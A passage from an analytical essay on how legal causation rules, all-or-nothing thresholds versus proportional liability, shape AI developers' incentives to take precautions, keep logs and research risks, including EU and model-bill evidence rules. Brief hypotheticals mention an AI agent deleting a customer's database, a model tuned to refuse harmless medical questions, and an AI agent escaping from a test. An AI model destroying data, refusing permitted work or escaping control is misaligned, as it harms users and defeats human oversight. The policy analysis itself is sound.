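The overpayment is nβL and the underpayment is pαL, so both are small when few accidents are ambiguous. Shavell thinks this is normal in tort law, because there is seldom much doubt about, for example, whose truck hit a pedestrian, and he recommends no general change to the rule. Proportional liability is more attractive where doubt about causation is common, as with many environmental and health risks. AI developers face both situations. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the records will probably show what happened, so the choice of rule will hardly matter. But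 most cases may be ambiguous when they involve scam messages that a person could also have written.

The two errors also differ in how large they can be. The developer pays less than double the ambiguous harm it caused when c is above 50% (1/c times that harm), but pays for none of it when c is at or below 50%. A legislator who thinks most AI harms will have a c of 80% or 90% can accept the threshold rule with little loss of accuracy, because the developer would overpay for ambiguous accidents by only 25% or 11%. The case for changing the rule depends mainly on harms whose c is below 50% or not far above it.

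### How precautions change the bill

Paying too much does not necessarily make a developer take too much care. What matters for care is how much a precaution reduces the bill, and this can be right even when the bill itself is wrong. Shavell gives three examples under strict liability and the threshold rule, again with a loss of 1,000:

| Effect of care on the developer's accident risk | c without and with care | Expected liability without and with care | Developer saves | Society saves |
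|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 28% | 80%, 79% | 350, 330 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% to 6% | 80%, 44% | 350, 20 | 330 | 240 |
| 10% to 8% | 20%, 17% | 50, 40 | 10 | 20 |

In the example with a fall from 30% to 28%, c stays above 50% with or without the precaution. The developer pays 50 too much either way, but the precaution saves the developer 20, the same amount it saves society. The developer will therefore take the precaution if it costs less than 20, which is the right decision.

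In the example with a fall from 30% to 6%, care lowers c below the threshold for liability. The developer would spend up to 330 on a precaution that saves society 240. Of the 90 difference, 50 is the cost of background accidents that the developer no longer has to pay for, and 40 is the cost of ambiguous accidents that it still causes but is no longer liable for.

In the example with a fall from 10% to 8%, the background risk is higher, at 30%, and c stays below 50%. Half of the developer's accidents are ambiguous, so it pays for only half of the harm it causes. A precaution that costs 15 would prevent 20 of harm but save the developer only 10, so the developer will not take it.

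Under proportional liability, taking care saves the developer as much as it saves society in all three examples. In the last one, expected liability is 100 without care (5% × 1,000 for clear accidents plus 25% × 200 for ambiguous ones) and 80 with care. The developer therefore takes any precaution that costs less than 20.

### The cliff at 50%

The jump in the second example is easier to see in the running example. Suppose the developer's model is more dangerous, so 150 frauds succeed each year instead of 100. The background is still 60 frauds, each fraud still costs $1 million, and all the frauds are ambiguous. The table shows what happens as the developer adds safeguards.

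| Successful frauds | Frauds the model caused | c | Threshold bill | Proportional bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60% | $150 million | $90 million |
| 130 | 70 | 54% | $130 million | $70 million |
| 121 | 61 | 50.4% | $121 million | $61 million |
| 120 | 60 | 50% | 0 | $60 million |
| 110 | 50 | 45% | 0 | $50 million |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 0 | $20 million |

A safeguard that reduces frauds from 150 to 110 prevents $40 million of harm. Under the threshold rule, it saves the developer $150 million in liability, so the developer would install it even if it cost $100 million. Once there are only 110 frauds, further precautions save the developer nothing, so it would not spend even $1 million on a second safeguard that prevented another 30 frauds.

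Most of the developer's savings come from preventing a single fraud. As frauds fall from 150 to 121, each one prevented saves the developer $1 million, as it should. Preventing one more saves $121 million. A developer that can measure its own risk therefore has a reason to reduce frauds to 120 and no further.

The developer can reach the same point by changing how many people it serves. In a footnote, Shavell extends the model to an activity whose scale the party can choose, and finds that the party may choose the largest scale at which c does not exceed the threshold. Suppose that each million users of the AI model adds 10 frauds and that the developer could serve up to nine million users. If each million users earns it $12 million, which is more than the $10 million of harm, it should serve all nine million. Under the threshold rule, however, it would earn $108 million and owe $150 million,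 so it does better to stop at six million users, where it earns $72 million and owes nothing. If each million users earns it only $8 million, it should serve none, but it will again serve six million because it pays for none of the harm.

The threshold bill can also change without any action by the developer. Suppose the developer still causes 90 frauds a year, but background frauds rise from 60 to 95. Its c falls from 60% to 49%, so its threshold bill falls from $150 million to zero. Its proportional bill stays at $90 million.

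Real juries might soften the cliff, because jurors who know that a finding of 49% would leave the victim with nothing may prefer to find 51%. The closest evidence for AI cases concerns shares of fault, where some American rules also make payments jump at a fixed percentage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. Some then learned about a rule with a jump and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay. They rarely moved a party's share across the jump, and those who did gave other reasons, such as a new assumption about the facts. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's observational study of real juries, which were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing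 so would deny the victim any damages. Neither study measured findings about the probability of causation. Together they suggest that some juries may adjust their findings, but probably too few for a developer to ignore the cliff.

### Other thresholds and the best all-or-nothing rule

Moving the threshold by legislation would only change which developers pay too much and which pay too little. If the threshold were 40%, the developer with a c of 44% would pay 375 instead of 240, for true harm of 300. If it were 85%, the developer with a c of 80% would pay 100 instead of 350. In the original running example, a threshold of 30% would make the developer pay $100 million for $40 million of harm. The jump from paying nothing to paying for every fraud would then come between 85 and 86 frauds.

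A threshold of zero would remove the cliff, since the developer would pay for every ambiguous accident however careful it was. Its incentive to take care would be correct, as in Shavell's example where c is always above the line. But it would also pay for all the ambiguous background accidents. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000), a survey of the economic literature, reports that Shavell calls the effect of such liability on useful activities "crushing".

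Shavell also asks what a court should do if it must award either full damages or nothing but may consider more than c. Take the example in which c is 80%. If the court awards damages in ambiguous cases, the developer's expected liability is 350. If it does not, expected liability is 100, from the clear cases alone. Either decision can cause a mistake:

- With liability, developers whose activity is worth between 300 and 350 give it up, although it is worth more than the harm it does.
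- Without liability, developers whose activity is worth between 100 and 300 carry on, although it is worth less than the harm it does.

The court should choose whichever decision causes the smaller total loss. This depends on how many developers fall in each range. If most have activities worth between 300 and 350, the court should award nothing in ambiguous cases, even though the defendant probably caused the harm. In Shavell's notation, where v is the value of the activity to the developer and f(v) describes how common each value is, the court should impose liability when

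The integral of (v − pL) f(v) from v = pL to v = pL + nβL is less than the integral of (pL − v) f(v) from v = pL − pαL to v = pL.

If every value of v in these ranges is equally common, the two sides are proportional to (nβL)² and (pαL)². The court should then impose liability when pα exceeds nβ, that is, when c exceeds 50%. This simple model gives modest support to the ordinary 50% threshold when a court must choose between full liability and none and has no idea how valuable such activities are.

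To do better than that, a court would need to know p, n, L, α and β, as well as how much developers like the defendant gain from their activities. If the analysis included precautions, the court would also need to know what they cost and how well they work. A developer's gain from one AI model is hard to measure even with full access to its accounts, because much of the gain comes from research that also benefits later models. Even the best decision would be imperfect, since the developer would pay either 350 or 100 and never 300.

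Shavell suggests that courts that relax the threshold in certain kinds of cases may be moving towards this criterion. The legal scholar Wex Malone argued in 1956 that courts often relax it for policy reasons, for example in suits over failures to rescue seamen. But a developer cannot easily plan around a threshold that a court adjusts after the accident. Under proportional liability, the court does not have to estimate the value of the developer's business.

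### Negligence

The threshold rule distorts precautions less often under negligence, because a developer that takes due care pays no damages. Shavell assumes that courts require a precaution exactly when it costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose that a precaution costs 10 and reduces the developer's accident risk from 30% to 28%, and that c is above 50% with or without it. A careless developer expects to pay 350, while a careful one pays only the 10 for the precaution. The developer will therefore take the precaution and has no reason to do more. The 350 includes 50 for background accidents, but this doesn't lead to excessive precautions, because a careful developer avoids the whole 350.

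This incentive remains even if victims usually don't win. If the developer had a 95% chance of escaping liability for the 300 of harm it causes, its expected liability would be 15, and it would still spend 10 to avoid that. Under strict liability, a much lower chance of escaping liability would remove the incentive. If the developer escaped liability two-thirds of the time, the same precaution would reduce its expected liability only from 100 to 93, so it would not spend the 10.

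The threshold rule can still lead a developer to take too little care if c is always below 50% and many accidents are ambiguous. In Shavell's example, the background risk is 30%, and the developer's risk is 3% without care and 1% with it. Care costs 18 and prevents 20 of harm. Half of the developer's accidents and two-thirds of the background ones are ambiguous, so c is only 7% when the developer is careless. Under the threshold rule, a careless developer pays only for accidents it clearly caused. These cost it 15 on average, which is less than the 18 it would spend on care, so it doesn't take care. Under proportional liability, it would also pay 7% of the loss in each ambiguous case. This raises its average liability to 30, so it takes care.

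In all these examples, a careless developer pays for all the harm it causes, but a negligence claim covers only the harm that due care would have prevented. Ben-Shahar reports that the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan pointed out this mismatch between the economic models and tort doctrine.

Correcting it greatly affects the choice of rule. In the example where care reduces a 30% risk to 28%, carelessness causes only 20 of the 300 of harm. The probability that negligence caused an accident is therefore at most 7%, even when a log proves that the model was involved. Under the threshold rule, every claimant loses and the developer saves 10 by being careless. Under proportional liability, a careless developer would pay 20 in total, so it takes the precaution unless it expects to escape liability more than half the time.

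Many AI safeguards may have the same problem, since a filter that stops only a third of scam messages can still be well worth its cost. Pressman notes that Shavell proposed instead, in 2024, to make a negligent injurer liable for all the harm its acts cause, including harm that due care would not have prevented. That would restore the strong incentive in the 1983 examples. It would also make a developer that omitted one minor safeguard pay for accidents the safeguard could not have stopped, which is a serious risk if courts sometimes misjudge due care.

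Neither rule corrects excessive activity under negligence. Suppose the court decides that due care requires the $5 million filter from the running example, which leaves 80 successful frauds, 20 of them caused by the model. A developer that installs the filter pays nothing for those 20 frauds, so it will run the model if doing so earns more than $5 million, even though the model costs society $25 million with those frauds included. The problem gets worse if uncertainty about causation leads the developer to skip due care. In Shavell's example with a 3% risk, the careless developer's activity costs it 15 instead of 18, which gives it slightly more reason to do something it already does too much.

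Negligence with proportional liability may be enough for a legislator who mainly wants developers to adopt known safeguards. If the legislator also wants to discourage models whose harm would exceed their value even with those safeguards, strict liability is necessary because it makes the developer pay for the remaining harm.

### Recurring misses

A court that decides many unrelated cases will sometimes award too much and sometimes too little. Pressman observes that these errors can cancel out for a defendant whose cases fall evenly on both sides of 50%. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims over one type of fraud, with a c of 40%, and 100 over another, with a c of 60%. It caused 40 frauds of the first type and 60 of the second. Under the threshold rule, it pays nothing for the first type and $100 million for the second, which is the correct total for the 100 frauds it caused.

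But the total alone does not ensure the right incentives. If the developer can tell the two types of fraud apart, it knows that preventing the 40% type will save it nothing. Pressman accepts this exception and says the threshold rule deters too little when a defendant has reason to know its cases will fall below the threshold.

Levmore (1990), in *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*, and Farber (1990), in *Recurring Misses*, discussed defendants for whom c is always below the threshold. According to Ben-Shahar, both called this problem "recurring misses". Ben-Shahar gives the example of a manufacturer with 40% of the market for a harmful product. If no victim can identify who made the product that injured them, c for this manufacturer is 40% in every case, so it is never liable and has no financial reason to make the product safer.

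AI developers are likely to have recurring misses where their models add moderately to a harm that was already common. They can often predict these cases by sorting reported misuse by type and comparing each type with the situation before their model was available. Scam emails were common before language models, so c may be low for them. Live imitation of a relative's voice was much harder without AI, so c may be high. The threshold rule therefore gives a developer an incentive to concentrate on preventing voice imitation, even if it could prevent more harm by stopping scam emails.

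But if models become more useful to criminals while the background stays the same, c rises and may pass 50%. The developer would then go from paying for none of the ambiguous harm to paying for all of it, including the background, even if its model had changed only slightly.

### Assumptions that AI strains

Shavell's result that proportional liability produces the right incentives relies on several simplifying assumptions:

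- The court estimates c correctly, and its estimate changes when the developer takes more or less care.
- Liability does not affect the background risk.
- The developer's choices do not affect the shares of ambiguous accidents, α and β.
- Either the developer or the background causes an accident, but never both.
- The developer cares only about its average profit and can pay whatever it owes, and every victim with a valid claim brings it.
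- The value of the activity to the developer equals its value to society.

Overlap between causes is the easiest problem to solve. Shavell supposes that the developer's 30% risk and the 10% background risk are independent, so both would cause the accident 3% of the time. The developer then adds only 27 percentage points to the risk. If the court counts only accidents that would not have happened without the developer, the developer's expected liability under the proportional rule is 270, which still equals the expected harm it adds.

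A two-cause model is harder to apply to harms that pass through several people and companies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a generative AI system can cause harm through the actions of the company that developed it, the company that deployed it and the person who wrote the prompt. Shavell allows the background to include human conduct, provided that liability would not change that conduct much. This condition fits a scammer whom no court can reach, but it fits badly for a bank or a rival developer, which may change its precautions depending on who has to pay.

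The assumption that the court knows c is also doubtful. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) says that researchers have clearly identified the difficulty of proving causation for AI systems, whether liability depends on fault or on a defect.

Small errors in estimating c change the bill more often under proportional liability than under the threshold rule, but never abruptly. If the court in the running example estimates c at 45% instead of 40%, the proportional bill rises from $40 million to $45 million, while the threshold bill stays at zero. If it estimates 51%, the proportional bill rises to $51 million, while the threshold bill jumps from zero to $100 million.

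An outdated estimate does more damage to incentives than a slightly inaccurate one. Suppose a filter would reduce successful frauds from 100 to 80, but the court still uses the 40% from a study of the unfiltered model. The proportional bill falls from $40 million to 80 × $0.4 million, or $32 million. The developer saves only $8 million by preventing $20 million of harm, so it would reject a filter that cost $10 million. With an up-to-date c of 25%, the bill would fall to $20 million and the developer would install the filter. This problem could be common, since developers update their models every few months and studies take longer. A court can reduce it by letting the developer submit evidence on the model version the wrongdoer used, although the developer will be keener to do so when the evidence lowers c.

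The developer's profit is also a poor measure of an AI model's value, because users may gain much more from the model than they pay. Suppose a model earns its developer $30 million, gives users another $50 million of value and does $40 million of harm. The model is worth running, but a developer that pays for all the harm would lose $10 million. It could recover some of this by raising prices. If it cannot recover enough, a subsidy would be better than the threshold rule, because the developer would still pay for the harm and so keep its incentive to reduce it.

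The most doubtful assumption for AI concerns information that the developer controls. Shavell notes that care might change how many accidents are ambiguous, but keeps α and β fixed for simplicity. An AI developer strongly influences α, because it decides which conversations to log and how long to keep them. It may also know p far better than the court. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on frontier AI developers to discover and understand the risks of their models. The defendant can therefore choose not to do much of the research that would give a court an accurate c.

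## Accounting for what developers know and choose to record

The calculations so far assume that the developer, the victim and the court are equally uncertain about causation. In many AI disputes, the developer knows more than the others, or would have known more if it had kept records. A liability rule that works well under shared uncertainty can work badly when one side knows what caused the harm and gains by staying silent.

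### Three kinds of uncertainty

Pelled sorts disputed facts by who can find out the truth, and asks which rule gives the parties the best incentives in each situation.

Under mutual uncertainty, nobody can find out whether the developer's carelessness caused the harm. This happens when a court has to decide what would have happened in other circumstances, predict the future, or choose between parties that no one can tell apart. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to report ten users who threaten violence, and each then carries out an attack that does $10 million of harm. Reports would have led the police to prevent three of the attacks, so the carelessness caused $30 million of harm, but nobody can say which three. Since c is 30% for each attack, the developer pays nothing under the threshold rule. Under proportional liability, it pays $3 million for each attack, or $30 million in total.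 Pelled therefore favors proportional liability for mutual uncertainty.

Under institutional uncertainty, both parties know the truth but the court does not. Suppose an AI agent deletes a business customer's data, causing a loss of $10 million. The customer claims that on an unrecorded call, the developer's engineer told it to switch off the step that asks a human for approval. Both companies know this is false, but the court finds it 30% likely. The customer would recover $3 million under proportional liability but nothing under an all-or-nothing threshold rule. If the court found the lie 60% likely, the customer would recover $6 million under proportional liability and $10 million under the threshold rule. Pelled prefers an all-or-nothing rule in such cases on the assumption that the truth is usually easier to prove than a lie.

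Disputes about amounts work similarly. In Pelled's example, a debtor says that $100 of a loan is still unpaid, the creditor says $800, and the court thinks the creditor is 60% likely to be right. A court that must choose one of the two figures awards $800, while a court that averages them, weighted by likelihood, awards $520. Averaging rewards both sides for exaggerating, but if the court has to choose, each side gains by moving its figure closer to the truth. Some arbitrators choose between the two figures, but courts usually refuse to.

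Under unilateral uncertainty, only one party can find out the facts. In Pelled's example, a driver knows her own speed, but the court can estimate it only to within 10 miles an hour. If she drives at the limit of 60, she has a 50% chance of having to pay for an accident, so she expects to bear only half of any extra harm, which tempts her to speed. But driving more slowly also improves the evidence in her favor. Suppose that slowing from 60 to 59 costs her 10 and reduces the expected harm from 208 to 200. She should not slow down, since she would spend 10 to prevent 8 of harm. But she does, because her chance of liability falls to 45% and her expected liability falls from 104 to 90, saving her 14.

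Proportional liability weakens this second effect. Under the threshold rule, the driver is safe from liability at 50 miles an hour. Under proportional liability, a court that measures her speed at 55 still finds a 25% chance that she was speeding and makes her pay in proportion, so she is not completely safe until she slows to 40. Drivers therefore take less care under proportional liability, which is an improvement only if they would otherwise take too much care.

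Pelled expects too much care where evidence is plentiful, as in hospitals, where doctors order needless tests that they can easily prove they ordered. Too little care is more likely where evidence is scarce, such as evidence of what someone intended. AI developers may show both patterns. A developer might make its model refuse harmless medical questions because refusals look good in a log, but rush a release because no document records why it chose the date.

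The table places some AI disputes in this scheme.

| Disputed fact | Who can find out | Rule with better incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fraud would have succeeded without the model | Nobody | Proportional |
| Whether the police would have prevented an attack after a warning | Nobody | Proportional |
| Whether the scammer used this developer's model | The developer, from its logs | Depends on the evidence |
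| Whether the developer skipped a safety test | The developer | Depends on the evidence |
| What a developer told a business customer on a call | Both parties | All-or-nothing |

A single lawsuit can include several of these disputes, and Pelled has the court apply a rule to each fact separately. But-for causation always involves a hypothetical world, so some of the uncertainty about it is mutual. The rest may disappear once the developer produces its logs.

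In Pelled's scheme, a driver who never looks at her speedometer still counts as the informed party, because she could have looked. By the same reasoning, a developer that deletes its logs still counts as the informed party, because it could have kept them. If a statute limits proportional liability to harms that no one can trace, it should exclude harms that the developer could have traced at a reasonable cost.

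### Doubt about whether the developer was careless

*Preponderance of Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet, 2006) finds that the preponderance standard, combined with ordinary rules on admissible evidence, gives potential injurers the strongest possible incentive to take care when evidence about their behavior is imperfect. This holds even if the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort what they present. The finding seems to contradict Shavell's support for proportional liability. The analysis leaves out the cost of litigation.

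Suppose a developer can spend $7 million on a safety review that reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 20% to 12%. The review prevents $8 million of expected harm, so due care requires it. After an accident, the court cannot tell whether the review took place, but it can see whether the developer's internal records are orderly. A careful developer has orderly records 80% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. Assume that causation is not in dispute and that, before seeing the records, the court thinks the developer is equally likely to have been careful or careless. The court then puts the chance that the developer was careless at 75% if the records are messy (60/80) and 33% if they are orderly (40/120).

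| | Threshold rule | Damages proportional to the chance of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer's expected liability | $12 million | $11.7 million |
| Careful developer's expected liability | $2.4 million | $5 million |
| Saving from the review | $9.6 million | $6.7 million |

The developer carries out the review under the threshold rule but not under the proportional one. Under proportional liability, careful developers pay some damages because of the doubt that remains about them, and careless developers pay less than full damages because of the same doubt, so developers gain less by being careful.

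The same reasoning applies to any kind of evidence. Let a(e) be the share of the loss that the court awards when it sees evidence e. For a given accident, the gap between what a careless and a careful developer expect to pay, as a share of the loss, is

the sum over all e of a(e) × [P(e if careless) − P(e if careful)]

If the award a(e) cannot exceed 1, the gap is largest when the court awards full damages for evidence that a careless developer is more likely to produce than a careful one, and nothing otherwise. If the court starts with even odds, this is the threshold rule.

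Shavell's result is compatible with Demougin and Fluet's because the two concern different facts. In Shavell's model, the doubt is about which source caused the accident, and the developer knows no more about that than the court. Demougin and Fluet consider doubt about the developer's own conduct. They also ask which rule gives the largest incentive, while Shavell asks which rule makes the incentive equal to the harm. The largest incentive can be too large, as in the example, where the threshold rule saves the developer $9.6 million for preventing $8 million of harm. Pelled similarly criticizes Demougin and Fluet's models for allowing for the possibility of too little care but not too much.

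A statute can therefore use the threshold rule for carelessness and proportional liability for causation, as proportional liability already does here. But this combination needs good evidence of carelessness. In the example, carelessness raises the accident risk from 12% to 20%, so it causes 8 of every 20 accidents and c is 40%. If the court awards 40% of the loss whenever the records are messy, the review saves the developer only $3.8 million, so the developer skips it. If the court could always tell whether the review took place, the saving would be $8 million and the developer would carry it out. With a threshold rule for causation as well, the saving would be zero in both cases, because c is below 50%.

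### What evidence is worth to the developer

In the running example, 60 of the 100 scammers used the model, including the 40 who needed it. Without logs, c is 40% for every victim. If the court sees logs, c is 67% for the 60 victims whose scammers used the model and zero for the other 40. The table also includes the more dangerous model from the previous section, which causes 90 of 150 frauds, again with 20 scammers who used it without needing it.

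| | No logs | Logs available to the court |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 frauds, threshold rule | 0 | $60 million |
| 40 of 100 frauds, proportional liability | $40 million | $40 million |
| 90 of 150 frauds, threshold rule | $150 million | $110 million |
| 90 of 150 frauds, proportional liability | $90 million | $90 million |

Under the threshold rule, logs cost the first developer $60 million and save the second $40 million. The rule therefore discourages logging where the model moderately increases a common harm. Under proportional liability, logs do not change total liability. They raise c in some cases and lower it in others, and these changes cancel out if the court updates correctly.

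This neutrality disappears if the developer can choose which logs to show. Suppose it produces only the 40 logs that clear it, and the court continues to use 40% for the remaining victims. Its proportional liability drops to 60 × $0.4 million, or $24 million. To prevent this, the court has to order disclosure of all the logs or treat failure to produce a log as evidence of use.

Research that changes the court's estimate for the whole group has a different effect. If outsiders believe that c is 25% and the developer's unpublished evaluation puts it at 40%, publishing the evaluation raises the developer's liability for 100 frauds from $25 million to $40 million under the proportional rule and leaves it at zero under the threshold rule. But if the evaluation would raise the estimate from 45% to 55%, publishing it adds $10 million under the proportional rule and $100 million under the threshold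 rule. Pelled notes more generally that the value of evidence to a party is constant under proportional liability, whereas under the threshold rule it is small in clear cases and very large in borderline ones.

An evaluation can also show the developer how to prevent harm. Suppose the developer needs a $1 million evaluation before it can build the $5 million filter that prevents 20 frauds. Under proportional liability, the filter saves the developer $20 million, which covers both costs, but under the threshold rule the developer has no financial reason to run the evaluation. Proportional liability therefore rewards the developer for researching risks it can reduce, but penalizes it for publishing bad news about risks it can't.

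Investigating incidents can also cost the developer money, because victims who learn that AI was involved may file claims. Neither liability rule gives the developer a reason to tell them. If only 30 of the 100 fraud victims suspect that AI was involved, the developer pays 30 × $0.4 million, or $12 million, under proportional liability. Telling the other 70 would add $28 million.

### Whether liability discourages research into risks

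Ramakrishnan argues that companies with dangerous products often avoid testing them, partly because bad results hurt sales and reputation, and that the prospect of lawsuits makes them more reluctant. A company that studies a risk can point to the research as proof of due care. But the research can also be evidence of causation and show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. In other industries, regulators counteract this by requiring tests. Ramakrishnan says AI development has no such regime, but also cites new California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

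Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of culpability would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and evidence of causation would become more damaging to the developer. The article gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers, or to offer access through its own servers, which can log every use. Open weights are riskier, but they make it harder for victims of a cyberattack to prove that this model was involved. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the danger that a jury will call the release careless, a counterweight that strict liability removes.

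This argument assumes the ordinary threshold for causation. Suppose the model in the running example causes 40 frauds with logged access and 60 with open weights, on top of the same 60 background frauds. With open weights, c is 60/120, or exactly 50%. Under strict liability with the threshold rule, the developer pays $60 million for the safer release and nothing for the more dangerous one. Under proportional liability, it pays $40 million for the safer release and $60 million for the more dangerous one. Proportional liability therefore corrects the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, but only if the court can estimate how many frauds the open model caused, which is difficult when nobody can observe its use.

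Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not hired credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's officers and directors could be personally liable if it had no such evaluators. They could also be liable if it had omitted a safeguard that a comparable developer used and the omission was plausibly a but-for cause of the catastrophe.

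A developer pays the extra damages only if a suit against it succeeds. Under the threshold rule, a developer whose c is always 40% never loses a suit, so it never pays the extra damages. Under proportional liability, every partial award could trigger them if the statute counts a partial award as a success. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully offset the incentive to avoid evidence, and concludes that developers also need to be regulated before harm occurs.

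### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

A legislature can respond to missing evidence by changing who loses when it is missing, rather than by increasing damages. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover pure economic loss, so the fraud victims in the running example probably could not use it.

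Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can obtain relevant evidence the defendant holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile documents that did not previously exist. Judges can restrict access to trade secrets. Article 10 lists several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order the disclosure of AI system logs in contract and tort claims. If a party refuses without justification to produce documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the damage results from a breach of the Act, the court presumes causation.

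| Source | What the claimant relies on | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| EU directive | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect |
| EU directive | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| EU directive | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
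| EU directive | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |
| Italian decree | The damage derives from a breach of the AI Act | Causation |

A developer that withholds logs faces a presumption of defect but not, directly, a presumption of causation. The claimant might try to add the second presumption by arguing that a presumed defect counts as established and that the damage is typical of it. The directive does not specify whether courts should accept this argument.

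The duty to disclose also does not cover logs that were never kept, because it applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under the directive's preamble, a court should presume a defect if the law requires a product to be able to log its operation and it cannot. But according to Mondaq, the AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, while chatbots mainly have transparency duties. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Many developers can therefore still choose not to log without triggering this presumption.

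The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Some summaries use the original wording, "after 9 December", which the EU has since corrected, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. An AI model released earlier can come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

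Member states must pass their own implementing laws by the same date, and many looked likely to be late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still published no draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. The laws may also differ, because Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there.

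The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the center-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants a law that covers the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Someone harmed by an AI agent that escaped from a test would probably need another basis for a claim.

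### What a presumption does to a 30% case

Suppose 100 users of a defective companion chatbot each suffer $1 million in psychological harm, and the defect caused the harm to 30 of them. Nobody can tell which 30, so c is 30% for each user.

| Rule | Each user receives | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional liability | $300,000 | $30 million |
| Unrebutted presumption of causation | $1 million | $100 million |

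A presumption of causation is therefore another all-or-nothing rule. It replaces a $30 million underpayment with a $70 million overpayment. A developer that reduced injuries from 100 to 99 would save $1 million whether or not it would have caused the injury it prevented.

The directive leaves open two points that determine whether a 30% case leads to full damages. First, it requires a "likely" causal link in cases of excessive difficulty but gives no percentage. According to its preamble, the usual standard of proof in national law often demands a high degree of probability, and this presumption should be easier to obtain. In a country where the usual standard is 50%, "likely" must therefore mean less than 50% for the presumption to help anyone. Second, the directive does not specify what rebuts a presumption. If the developer only has to show that it probably did not cause the injury, the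 30% figure rebuts the presumption and the user receives nothing. If the developer has to prove what else caused the injury, it will usually fail and pay in full.

A presumption has the advantage of giving the developer a reason to keep evidence. Suppose that logs would show harmful conversations with 40 of the 100 users, including all 30 whom the defect injured. Under the presumption, the developer pays $100 million if it has no logs. If it has them, it can rebut 60 of the claims and pays $40 million, so the logs save it $60 million. Under proportional liability, it pays $30 million with or without logs and may not bother to keep them.

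A drafter could combine the two approaches by having the court assume that the missing log would have shown a harmful conversation, but not that the conversation caused the harm. On that assumption, c would be 30/40, or 75%. Each user without a log would receive $750,000, and the developer would pay $75 million instead of $30 million. The $45 million difference would give the developer a reason to keep logs, and it would still pay less than under a full presumption of causation.

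### The Future of Life Institute's record-keeping duty

The Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for American states. The bill requires frontier developers to preserve evidence that they might otherwise never keep, including logs of a model's behavior, test results, incident reports and records of who could override the model or shut it down. They must preserve this evidence for at least six years after they deploy or release the model. If a developer fails to produce it, the court may assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case, which is called an adverse inference.

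The inference is weaker than the directive's presumptions in one respect, because the court "may" draw it but does not have to. It also covers only the factors the bill lists for deciding whether a model is defective, such as the quality of testing, security and human control, and causation is not among them. In the running example, a victim could use the missing logs to establish that the model was defective and still lose under the threshold rule, because c would remain at 40%. The developer would then save $60 million by not having the logs, as before.

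A state that adopts the bill could close this gap by extending the inference to whether the wrongdoer used the model. For each victim without a log, c would rise from 40% to 67%. Under the threshold rule, the developer would then pay for all 100 frauds, including the 40 in which the scammer never used its model. Under proportional liability, it would pay about $67 million, compared with $40 million if it had kept the logs. The state would also have to require developers to keep logs detailed enough to show whether the wrongdoer used the model. The bill requires records "sufficient to establish" the matters relevant to a defect, which may not include the conversation a particular victim needs.

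## Dividing liability when several companies could be the cause

Sometimes a court can be sure that an AI model made a harm possible but not know which developer's model it was. Suppose scammers committed 100 frauds by phoning each victim in the cloned voice of a relative. Each fraud cost the victim $1 million, and none would have succeeded without a voice-cloning model. Only three developers, A, B and C, offered such a model. A's model caused 45 of the frauds, B's caused 35 and C's caused 20, but nobody can match a particular fraud to a particular model. For every victim, c is therefore 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C. Under the threshold rule, a victim who sues all three developers will lose against each of them, even though one of them certainly caused the loss.

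These figures assume that the court ignores the possibility that a rival model could have been used instead. Otherwise c would be close to zero for all three companies, and no rule based on but-for causation would make any of them pay.

### How the threshold rule rewards confusion

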